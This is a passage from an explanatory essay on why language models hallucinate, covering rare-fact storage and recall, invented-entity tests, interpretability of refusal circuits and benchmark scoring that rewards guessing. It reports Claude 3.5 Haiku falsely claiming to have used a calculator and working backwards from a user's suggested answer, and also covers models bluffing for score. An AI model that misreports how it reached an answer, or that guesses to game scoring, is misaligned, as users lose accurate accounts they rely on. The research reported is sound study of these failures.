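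"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" measures how much models store about invented people in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Each birth date comes from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which makes 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. All of a person's attributes together come to about 47 bits, with the place of work adding none because the employer determines it. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they had met each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when they had met it 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of roughly four million such people at 1,000 exposures per fact, and two million at 100.

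These "exposures" are appearances of the fact in any wording, not passes through the data. In the main version of the experiment, software drew each sentence from 50 templates and shuffled the sentence order, so the model almost never saw the same biography twice. In another version, a language model wrote 40 biographies of each person. The limit of 2 bits held for both kinds of text. Allen-Zhu and Li also maintain that the models do more than recite, because they can use the stored facts to answer questions.

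"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters, storing 2 bits per parameter, could hold more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. A much larger model is therefore unlikely to miss a fact in Wikipedia for lack of room. More likely, the fact appeared too few times in training, particularly if most of the surrounding text was junk. In one test, where seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the model stored one-twentieth as much of the useful material after 100 exposures as it did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored slightly less than a model trained on clean data had stored after 100.

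When the researchers put a special marker in front of every useful passage, as if each Wikipedia paragraph began with the site's address, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold. So there is no fixed number of mentions after which a model can reliably recall a fact. A hundred mentions in a source that the model has learned to treat as informative can help recall more than several hundred scattered through low-quality text.

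The experiment doesn't establish what happens to facts that appear only once in training. Its lower setting was 100 exposures, and every invented person appeared equally often, whereas a real corpus mixes facts seen once with facts seen a million times.

### Things that never appear at all

Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because they assumed their software had missed a name. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) covers the zero-frequency case with questions about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen made up 62,411 of these by recombining pieces of real names. For technical terms, they fused words such as "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then used the result to replace a word in a real term such as "nuclear chemistry". For events and works, they joined a common pattern to an uncommon name, as in "Battle for Wagner". They kept only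 names with no match in a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

They then asked the models whether each thing exists, what it means, when it began and where it happened. They used another language model to decide whether the model had abstained, and if it hadn't, they counted the reply as a hallucination. Of six widely used small models tested on the full set, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate, 7.3%, and Gemma 3 12B the highest, 73.3%. The table gives results for a wider range of models on a sample of invented events, works and places.

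| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | Where did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 85% |

GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, usually identified an invented event as fake when asked directly, but it gave a location four times out of five when the question assumed the event was real. Schwartz's request for "specific holdings" likewise assumed that the cases existed. Neither size nor specialist training reliably prevented hallucination. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one. On invented legal terms, a model adapted for law hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 64% for a general comparison model, though a medical version of Gemma hallucinated about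 half as often as its base model on medical terms.

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to collect and check in bulk. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. Rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with rates on real concepts found at most 15 times in the corpus, but at only 0.322 with rates on common concepts. Models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented concepts, for example by admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo.

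The comparison shows only how willing models are to answer questions about subjects with little training data. A model that will describe a nonexistent festival will probably also describe an obscure one, but what it says about the obscure one may be true, and the comparison didn't measure how often such answers are wrong. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Abstention is an imperfect safeguard, since 11 of the 64 abstaining replies that the researchers read closely still contained something false or invented.

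### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer about a rarer fact doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. People often fail to produce a name that they would recognise at once. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but fails to recall.

Their test for whether a model has "encoded" a fact re-creates the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. For example, if an article says that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the researchers give the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about a hundred words, and ask it to continue. In a second version, they replace the last sentence with a direct question. The model gets eight attempts at each version, without reasoning first. The fact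 counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version are right.

A fact counts as "known" only if the model passes a stricter test without being given the surrounding article. By the same majority rule, the model must correctly answer two differently worded questions about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11 to 12% even when they could "think" by writing intermediate text before answering. Model size affected storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share encoded but not recalled grew.

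A fact counted as "encoded" may not actually be stored in the model. A hundred words of context can narrow down an answer, and a model might guess correctly from them, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that anyone could guess. The standard for encoding is also deliberately lower than the standard for knowledge, requiring one success out of two rather than four out of four. A model that can say where Oasis first played but can't name the band from the venue counts as failing to recall the fact. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts on the direct questions and 74% on the reversed ones, so asking only in the direction of the original article would reveal fewer failures than the headline figure suggests.

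Still, two findings are hard to explain if the facts are missing. When the reversed question came with four possible answers, the models did at least about as well as on direct questions in the same format, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. Also, in models designed for thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of facts that weren't encoded. These questions need no chain of reasoning, so it is plausible that the extra text helps the model recall a fact it has already encoded.

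A study of the internal layers of smaller models gives a lower estimate. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the scores that decide the next token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined the earlier layers of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, just before each began to answer a PopQA question. They called the right answer readable if its first token scored higher in those layers than up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities.

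The layers were decoded in three ways because no single method is authoritative. Depending on the model and method, the right answer was readable in 23 to 43% of failures. The right answer would beat eight rivals by chance about one time in nine, and a control probe trained on scrambled labels found "readable" answers in 10 to 15% of failures. The properly trained probe exceeded that control by 14 to 21 percentage points. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16% of the failures. So these small models do encode the right answer in some of their failures, but probably in a minority of them.

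Ruscio and Thompson show that the same model can succeed or fail on a fact depending on trivial changes in the prompt's layout. For 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failing prompts per model, they copied the internal state from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. This restored the right first token in 56 to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when they copied the state from a different question. They don't claim that a model "knows" an answer they can decode. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in their own data, but they compared overall performance under two phrasings, where facts gained and facts lost can cancel out.

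But a correct first token often didn't lead to a correct answer. The researchers raised the right first token's score to a level typical of successful answers, which they could do only because they knew the answer. The models then started correctly on 83 to 92% of the questions they had previously failed, but finished correctly on only 31 to 38%. A model that can't complete a name even when given its beginning may well not have the name stored, though this one intervention can't prove it.

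### Competition from more common answers

One proposed reason that models fail to recall a stored fact is knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association displaces a rarer one. For example, a model asked about a lesser-known member of a group gives the answer that belongs to the famous member. Mallen and colleagues had already noticed a similar pattern, in which models asked for the colour of an object often gave the most frequent answer, such as red.

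In 2025 Zhang and colleagues proposed a "law" for this effect. As Li summarises it, the hallucination rate on a fact rises log-linearly with the popularity of the knowledge that suppresses it, so each tenfold increase in that popularity would add about the same number of percentage points to the error rate. If that is right, a fact's own frequency is not enough to predict the risk. Two facts with 50 mentions each could carry quite different risks if only one resembles a fact with a million.

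The internal measurements support part of this account. A model picks the right token *a* over its strongest rival *b* when the margin

*M* = score(*a*) − score(*b*)

is positive. Ruscio and Thompson split this margin into a part due to the particular question and a baseline, which they obtained by averaging the model's final internal state over all the questions. In 67 to 82% of failures the baseline alone already favoured the wrong token, and baseline scores were higher for tokens that are common in ordinary text. Some tilt is to be expected here, since the rival is by definition the token that won.

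But removing the tilt hardly helped. When they deleted the component of the internal state associated with token frequency, the eight main models recovered the right answer in only 2 to 5% of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2% for a random deletion of the same size. The larger problem was that the right answer itself had too little support. The experiment doesn't directly test the proposed law, because token frequency is different from a fact's popularity, but it counts against the idea that models store rare facts at full strength and fail to recall them only because famous ones interfere.

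Sources sometimes give different accounts of the same obscure fact, but *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out that rare-fact tests usually accept a single answer. A model that had kept the dominant account and lost the others would pass, so most tests can't detect the loss.

### How much of the error is missing data

Calderon and colleagues report separate results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Multiplying the share of facts encoded by the share of encoded facts the model recalls without thinking gives the following rough division.

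| Source of the facts | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed pages | 0.5% | 15% | 84% |
| Least-viewed pages | 5.5% | 35% | 60% |

About one in seven of the model's failures on facts from the least-viewed pages occur because it hasn't stored the fact. The failure rate for these facts is 24 percentage points higher than for popular ones, and about four-fifths of that difference comes from failures to recall stored facts. With thinking turned on, the model recalls about 83% of the facts it has stored from these pages, and facts it hasn't stored account for up to a quarter of the remaining failures.

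Even a fact classed as "not encoded" may have appeared in the training data. All these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on, so nearly every failure in the table involves a fact that was probably in the model's training data. The test hardly covers facts that are absent from the data, which are the subject of the singleton theorems.

The proportions are different for smaller models and for more obscure facts. The smallest Gemma had failed to store most of the facts. For large models, Wikipedia is a favourable case, because even its least-visited pages belong to a source that developers value and other sites copy. Nobody has run the encoding test on facts as obscure as those in Li's hardest tier. Li found that the benefit of thinking peaked in the middle tiers and disappeared in the hardest one. Since thinking mostly recovers facts that a model has stored,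 this suggests that the hardest facts are missing, though more frequent refusals in thinking mode make the comparison less clear.

The objection about recall therefore changes the explanation of these errors more than the prediction of where they will occur. Models are still most likely to get rare facts wrong, including those they have stored. But finding a fact in the training corpus, and even showing that the model can complete the original sentence, does not establish that the model will answer a plain question about it correctly.

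## Why a model answers when it does not know

Missing or unrecalled facts explain why a model can't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of saying that it doesn't know. Pretraining partly explains why it answers anyway. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting. The model had no information about any such person, but it continued with pickleball and explained that the game combines elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis. This is a reasonable prediction of text, since such a sentence nearly always ends with the name of a sport.

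When asked the same question in chat format, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. Tuning had evidently added something that stops it from guessing. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this mechanism inside the model and also found a case where it failed.

### The known-name circuit

Individual units inside a language model are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The Anthropic team therefore trained a substitute for part of the network that approximately reproduces its activity with 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a type of request. For a given prompt, the researchers diagrammed which features strengthened or weakened which others. They then tested the diagram by raising or lowering the activity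 of features in the original model.

For questions about people, they describe a mechanism that works roughly as follows.

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. These push the model towards an apology.
2. The parts of a personal name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
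3. If the name is well known, features specific to that person activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress both of the groups above.
4. Once the "can't answer" group is weak enough, the features that favour an actual answer determine the output.

Refusal is the default in this model, and recognising a name switches it off. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan's sport, the features for Jordan suppress the "can't answer" group of features, and it answers "Basketball". The word "sport" still activates features that favour naming a sport when the question is about Michael Batkin, but nothing suppresses the "can't answer" group, so the model apologises.

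But a familiar name can lead a model to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy didn't write it, so the answer is a hallucination but not a fabrication. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous member of their own team, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, and the model then guessed a plausible paper from his field.

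The interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Doing the same in the Batson prompt also caused a hallucination. Strongly suppressing these features in the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model refuse. In the Jordan prompt, suppressing them sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

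However, activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose the published examples from these successes. The Karpathy case is therefore good evidence that this kind of failure exists, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations arise this way.

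A model can also guess when no name is involved. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. When the prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, the model reasoned backwards from that answer. The last step was to multiply by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. Schwartz similarly supplied the conclusion in his first prompt and asked for an argument, but nobody has traced the internal activity behind the *Mata* answers, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

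### Entity recognition in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related features in smaller open models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They studied Google's Gemma 2 at 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two attributes of an entity right, such as a film's director and release date, they labelled the entity known. If it got every attribute wrong, they labelled the entity unknown. They discarded anything in between.

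They then searched for features that were active on one group but not the other. The best ones worked for all four types of entity. The "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma responded to "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Such features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

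To test whether these features affect behaviour, the team asked 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, which refused some of them. Turning up the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and altering the weights so that the model could no longer use this feature reduced the rate sharply. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. These results are stronger evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity causes refusal than that a signal of familiarity causes guessing. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

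The researchers had found these features in the base model, before any chat tuning, yet the same features controlled refusals in the tuned model. Tuning therefore probably connected refusal to a signal of familiarity that pretraining had already produced.

The same signal affects recall. When one of these models answers a question about a person, its early layers combine the parts of the name at the name's last token, and later attention heads extract the requested attribute from there. Those heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and turning up the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. A false "unknown" signal could therefore block recall of a fact the model has stored, though the experiment doesn't establish how often this happens when nobody manipulates the feature.

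Ferrando and colleagues labelled whole entities, not individual facts, so their experiment doesn't directly test the Karpathy type of error. Their interventions were also large, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state at that point. Asking the model whether it knew an entity was a poor check, because the smaller Gemma leaned towards "Yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, even if it had got everything about that entity wrong.

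### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers fine-tune a model partly by training it on example questions with good answers. If an answer contains a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining, fine-tuning trains it to state something it has no basis for. Several researchers had suspected that this teaches models to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this experimentally.

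The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions generated from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" Before fine-tuning, they tested what the model knew by asking each question in ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. For every prompt, they collected the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They grouped the rest by how reliably the top answers were right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

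The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

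where *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same for unknown facts. With a half-and-half dataset, a model that has learned only the known facts should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, the prediction drops to 36.4%. On seven kinds of question that didn't appear in the fine-tuning data, the effect went in the same direction but was less than half as large.

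The team also trained copies on one category of fact at a time.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Questions previously always right, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues use test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, so their results don't distinguish a model that has learned to guess from one that has lost facts. The last column suggests that losing facts, or losing access to them, is a large part of the effect. After long training on unknown facts, the model failed on over 40% of the questions it had always got right before. This is a real harm from careless fine-tuning, but they set out to test a somewhat different conjecture, that the model learns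 to assert things without a basis.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues (2024) ran controlled experiments with trivia and exam questions. They found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, its answer resembles the answers that came with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those answers were specific and confident, the model's answer is too, but if the developer replaces them with "I don't know", the model tends to say that instead. On this account, the model's response depends on how developers label the examples it can't answer, and they can change those labels.

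*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up study, describes another possible mechanism. It cites research by Sun and colleagues, who found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. This would produce wrong answers even if the model had no general tendency to make up answers. The study also criticises the earlier experiments for mixing different types of knowledge during training and for concentrating on questions answered from memory.

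Some developers do train models to abstain. As Ferrando and colleagues note, Google reported that including examples of refusal in Gemma 2's training data improved factuality, and Meta documented a similar process for Llama 3.1. Their models still guess often, though, which needs explaining if developers know how to teach abstention.

### How tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues use a statistical argument to explain errors from pretraining, but they attribute the guessing that persists after tuning to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that has probability *p* of being right therefore earns an average of *p* points by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday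 earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

They illustrate this with two imaginary models that have the same knowledge. Model A admits when it is uncertain and never hallucinates, while Model B always guesses when it is unsure. Model B will score higher on nearly every such test, and a developer who chooses by score will release Model B.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common this marking is. They took eight from two curated leaderboards and added SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. But under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which could include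 "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

The count of nine somewhat overstates the problem. One of the nine, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, where abstaining makes little sense. The paper also acknowledges that the larger collection behind one of the leaderboards includes tests on which "I don't know" can be the right answer. But its description is accurate for the factual and academic tests that developers like to advertise. Humanity's Last Exam separately reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't reward abstention either. A model could get every question wrong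 and still have a perfect calibration score by giving 0% confidence each time.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is familiar from school examinations. Several national exams in India deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. They suggest that each test question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

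*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. So answering has a positive expected score exactly when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. A random guess at a birthday now loses almost 3 points on average.

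| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Hallucination research has included penalties of this kind before, but this proposal differs from most earlier ones in stating the threshold in the question and in changing established benchmarks instead of adding specialised ones. Without a stated threshold, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single model will be best at every level of caution. If the question states the threshold, one model can adjust its caution to match, and an examiner can check whether it does by comparing its right and wrong answers at several thresholds.

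OpenAI's results show how much the marking can matter. In a post alongside the paper in September 2025, the company compared two of its models on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the rows below them show the scores in points per 100 questions after applying the penalties to those figures.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
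|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any real penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. But even with a penalty of 1, both scores are negative, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher than either model. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right only about 46% of the time when it answered. The penalised scores are a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty. The models also differ in ways other than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison illustrates the incentive but doesn't isolate its effect.

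### Objections to the incentive explanation

The marking argument proves that guessing maximises a score, but not that models guess because their developers pursued scores. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which a developer changed the marking and got a different model. Incentives that all developers share also don't easily explain why some models hallucinate more than others. In tests by Jung and Gonen, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated about ten times as often as Llama 3.1 8B, although Google and Meta compete on much the same leaderboards. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy was two points lower than its predecessor's. Incentives seem to be one influence on how developers tune a model, and developers can resist it.

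However, models that resist guessing can score lower for it. The newer version of Claude Opus did worse on Li's test of obscure facts, which Li attributes mostly to more frequent refusals. Anyone who looked only at the score would conclude that the newer version had less factual knowledge.

Another objection is that users want answers. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that people would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. If so, companies would still have a commercial reason to let models guess, even if better benchmarks stopped rewarding it. Abstention also deprives users of some answers. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, and that a model could do very well on their main test just by being unhelpful.

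The threshold rule also assumes that a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Suppose it is 80% confident in each of a set of claims, but only half of them are true. With a threshold of 0.75, it will answer and lose an average of 1 point per question. The Karpathy error may be an example, because the familiar name apparently suppressed the signal that would have led the model to abstain. Stating a penalty in the prompt does not correct a wrong confidence estimate. Applying the penalty during training might, since over many examples the model would learn which of its confident answers tend to be wrong.

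Damani and colleagues tried a version of this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They had a model state its confidence *q* with each answer. Its reward was 1 point for a right answer, minus the squared difference between *q* and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Under this rule a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A random birthday guess stated with 90% confidence loses about 0.8 points on average, while the same guess stated with almost no confidence scores about zero. They report that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. The rule teaches the model to state low confidence when it guesses but doesn't specifically reward abstaining, so it helps only if users see the stated confidence and take it into account.

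Scoring has also begun to change. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, introduced a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. The company added the test to its main index in January 2026, so at least one widely read leaderboard now penalises wrong guesses. Because a wrong answer loses only as much as a right one gains, a model still raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, even if it cites a court case to which it assigns only slightly better than even odds of existing.

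## How complex questions and long answers leave well-covered ground

Lawyers had written a great deal about each part of Schwartz's question, but little about the combination. A model can fail on such a question even if its training data covers each topic well, because it has to combine the topics and usually write a longer answer. Each extra step is another chance to go wrong, and an early mistake becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the rest.

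### Combinations outgrow any corpus

Suppose that a training corpus of ten billion documents covers 10,000 topics well and that every document discusses ten of them, which is a generous assumption. The table shows how many documents would discuss a given combination of topics if writers spread their attention evenly.

| Topics in the question | Possible combinations | Documents per combination |
|---|---|---|
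| 2 | 50 million | 9,000 |
| 3 | 167 billion | 7 |
| 4 | 416 trillion | 1 for every 200 combinations |
| 5 | 830 quadrillion | 1 for every 330,000 combinations |

Writers keep returning to the same few combinations of topics, so a typical combination has less coverage than the average. Once a question combines four common topics, there are usually no documents about all four.

A model can still get such a question right. There are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another, and anyone who has learned long multiplication can work out one they have never seen. An unseen combination is risky only to the extent that the model relies on similar examples in its training data instead of applying a general method. Three groups of researchers tested this in 2023. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are partly out of date, but they show what to look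 for in newer models.

### Multiplication, puzzles and matched patterns

To multiply 7 by 49 on paper, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6 to get 34, which makes the answer 343. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew such problems as graphs in which each point is a partial result. They used multiplication, logic puzzles about which owner and pet belong in which house, and a task of picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two adjacent ones. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to almost zero as the problems got larger.

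To test whether the models had seen too few examples, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly every one up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but did very badly on larger ones. Training it on fully written-out steps didn't fix this, and neither did two much longer training runs, which cost $50,000 and $40,000.

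Dziri and colleagues then looked for the partial computations behind each test problem in the fine-tuning data. These appeared significantly more often when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the model was matching pieces of familiar calculations. The model also learned shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication. A wrong answer can therefore have the right length, first digit and last digit.

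The model's written steps did not reliably show how it reached its answer. On one size of problem it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers had at least one error in the working.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Pretraining rewards models for predicting likely text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected this to affect even tasks in which likelihood should be irrelevant, such as decoding a simple cipher. In the rot-13 cipher, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so any coded message has exactly one correct reading.

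Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

For a cipher, the first factor should determine the answer, because it is zero for every reading but one. But a model estimates it imperfectly and gives wrong readings some probability. The second factor, how probable the output is as ordinary text, then biases the model towards familiar sentences. GPT-4 decoded rot-13, a common cipher on the internet, much better than ciphers that shift letters by other amounts. In a less common cipher, it decoded a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The output is fluent and keeps some of the original's shape, but it is invented.

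The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Write in Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | The text supplied | 21% | 11% |

Across eleven tasks, McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the text supplied affected models' performance less than the probability of the correct answer. Someone who judges risk by how unusual a question looks could therefore miss an important part of it, since an ordinary question can have a very unusual answer. *Mata* may be an example. The honest reply to "show me specific holdings" was that there were none, which is an unusual reply to such a request. McCoy and colleagues did not test requests of that kind, though, and they claim only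 that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed 11 tasks to separate general skill from familiarity with the usual version. One change was to do addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 15 makes 43 instead of 42. The method of adding and carrying is otherwise the same. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers.

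| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |

A model might fail because it ignores the instruction to use another base. To check, the researchers asked it for the number that follows a given one in each base. GPT-4 answered correctly 90% of the time in base 9, which suggests that it mostly understood the rule but often failed to apply it when adding.

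GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to the usual base 10. In this task, how common a variant was mattered more than how similar it was to the usual one. Similarity mattered more with guitar chords. Accuracy generally fell as the strings' tuning moved further from the standard, except for one popular alternative tuning on which GPT-4 did best. No single measure of distance from the training data would have predicted both results.

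The same pattern appeared in logic. GPT-4 judged 93.8% of arguments correctly when their premises mostly agreed with common sense, and 74.1% after the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict it. Wu and colleagues admit that the altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's base-9 accuracy to 88.4%, so the model had some general ability that it did not show when given only an instruction. Models that did well on the usual tasks also generally did well on the altered ones. These results are consistent with models using a mixture of general methods and memorised procedures.

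### The same tests on a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. Developers train such models to think at length before they answer by rewarding them for correct results. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier work, this time with o1.

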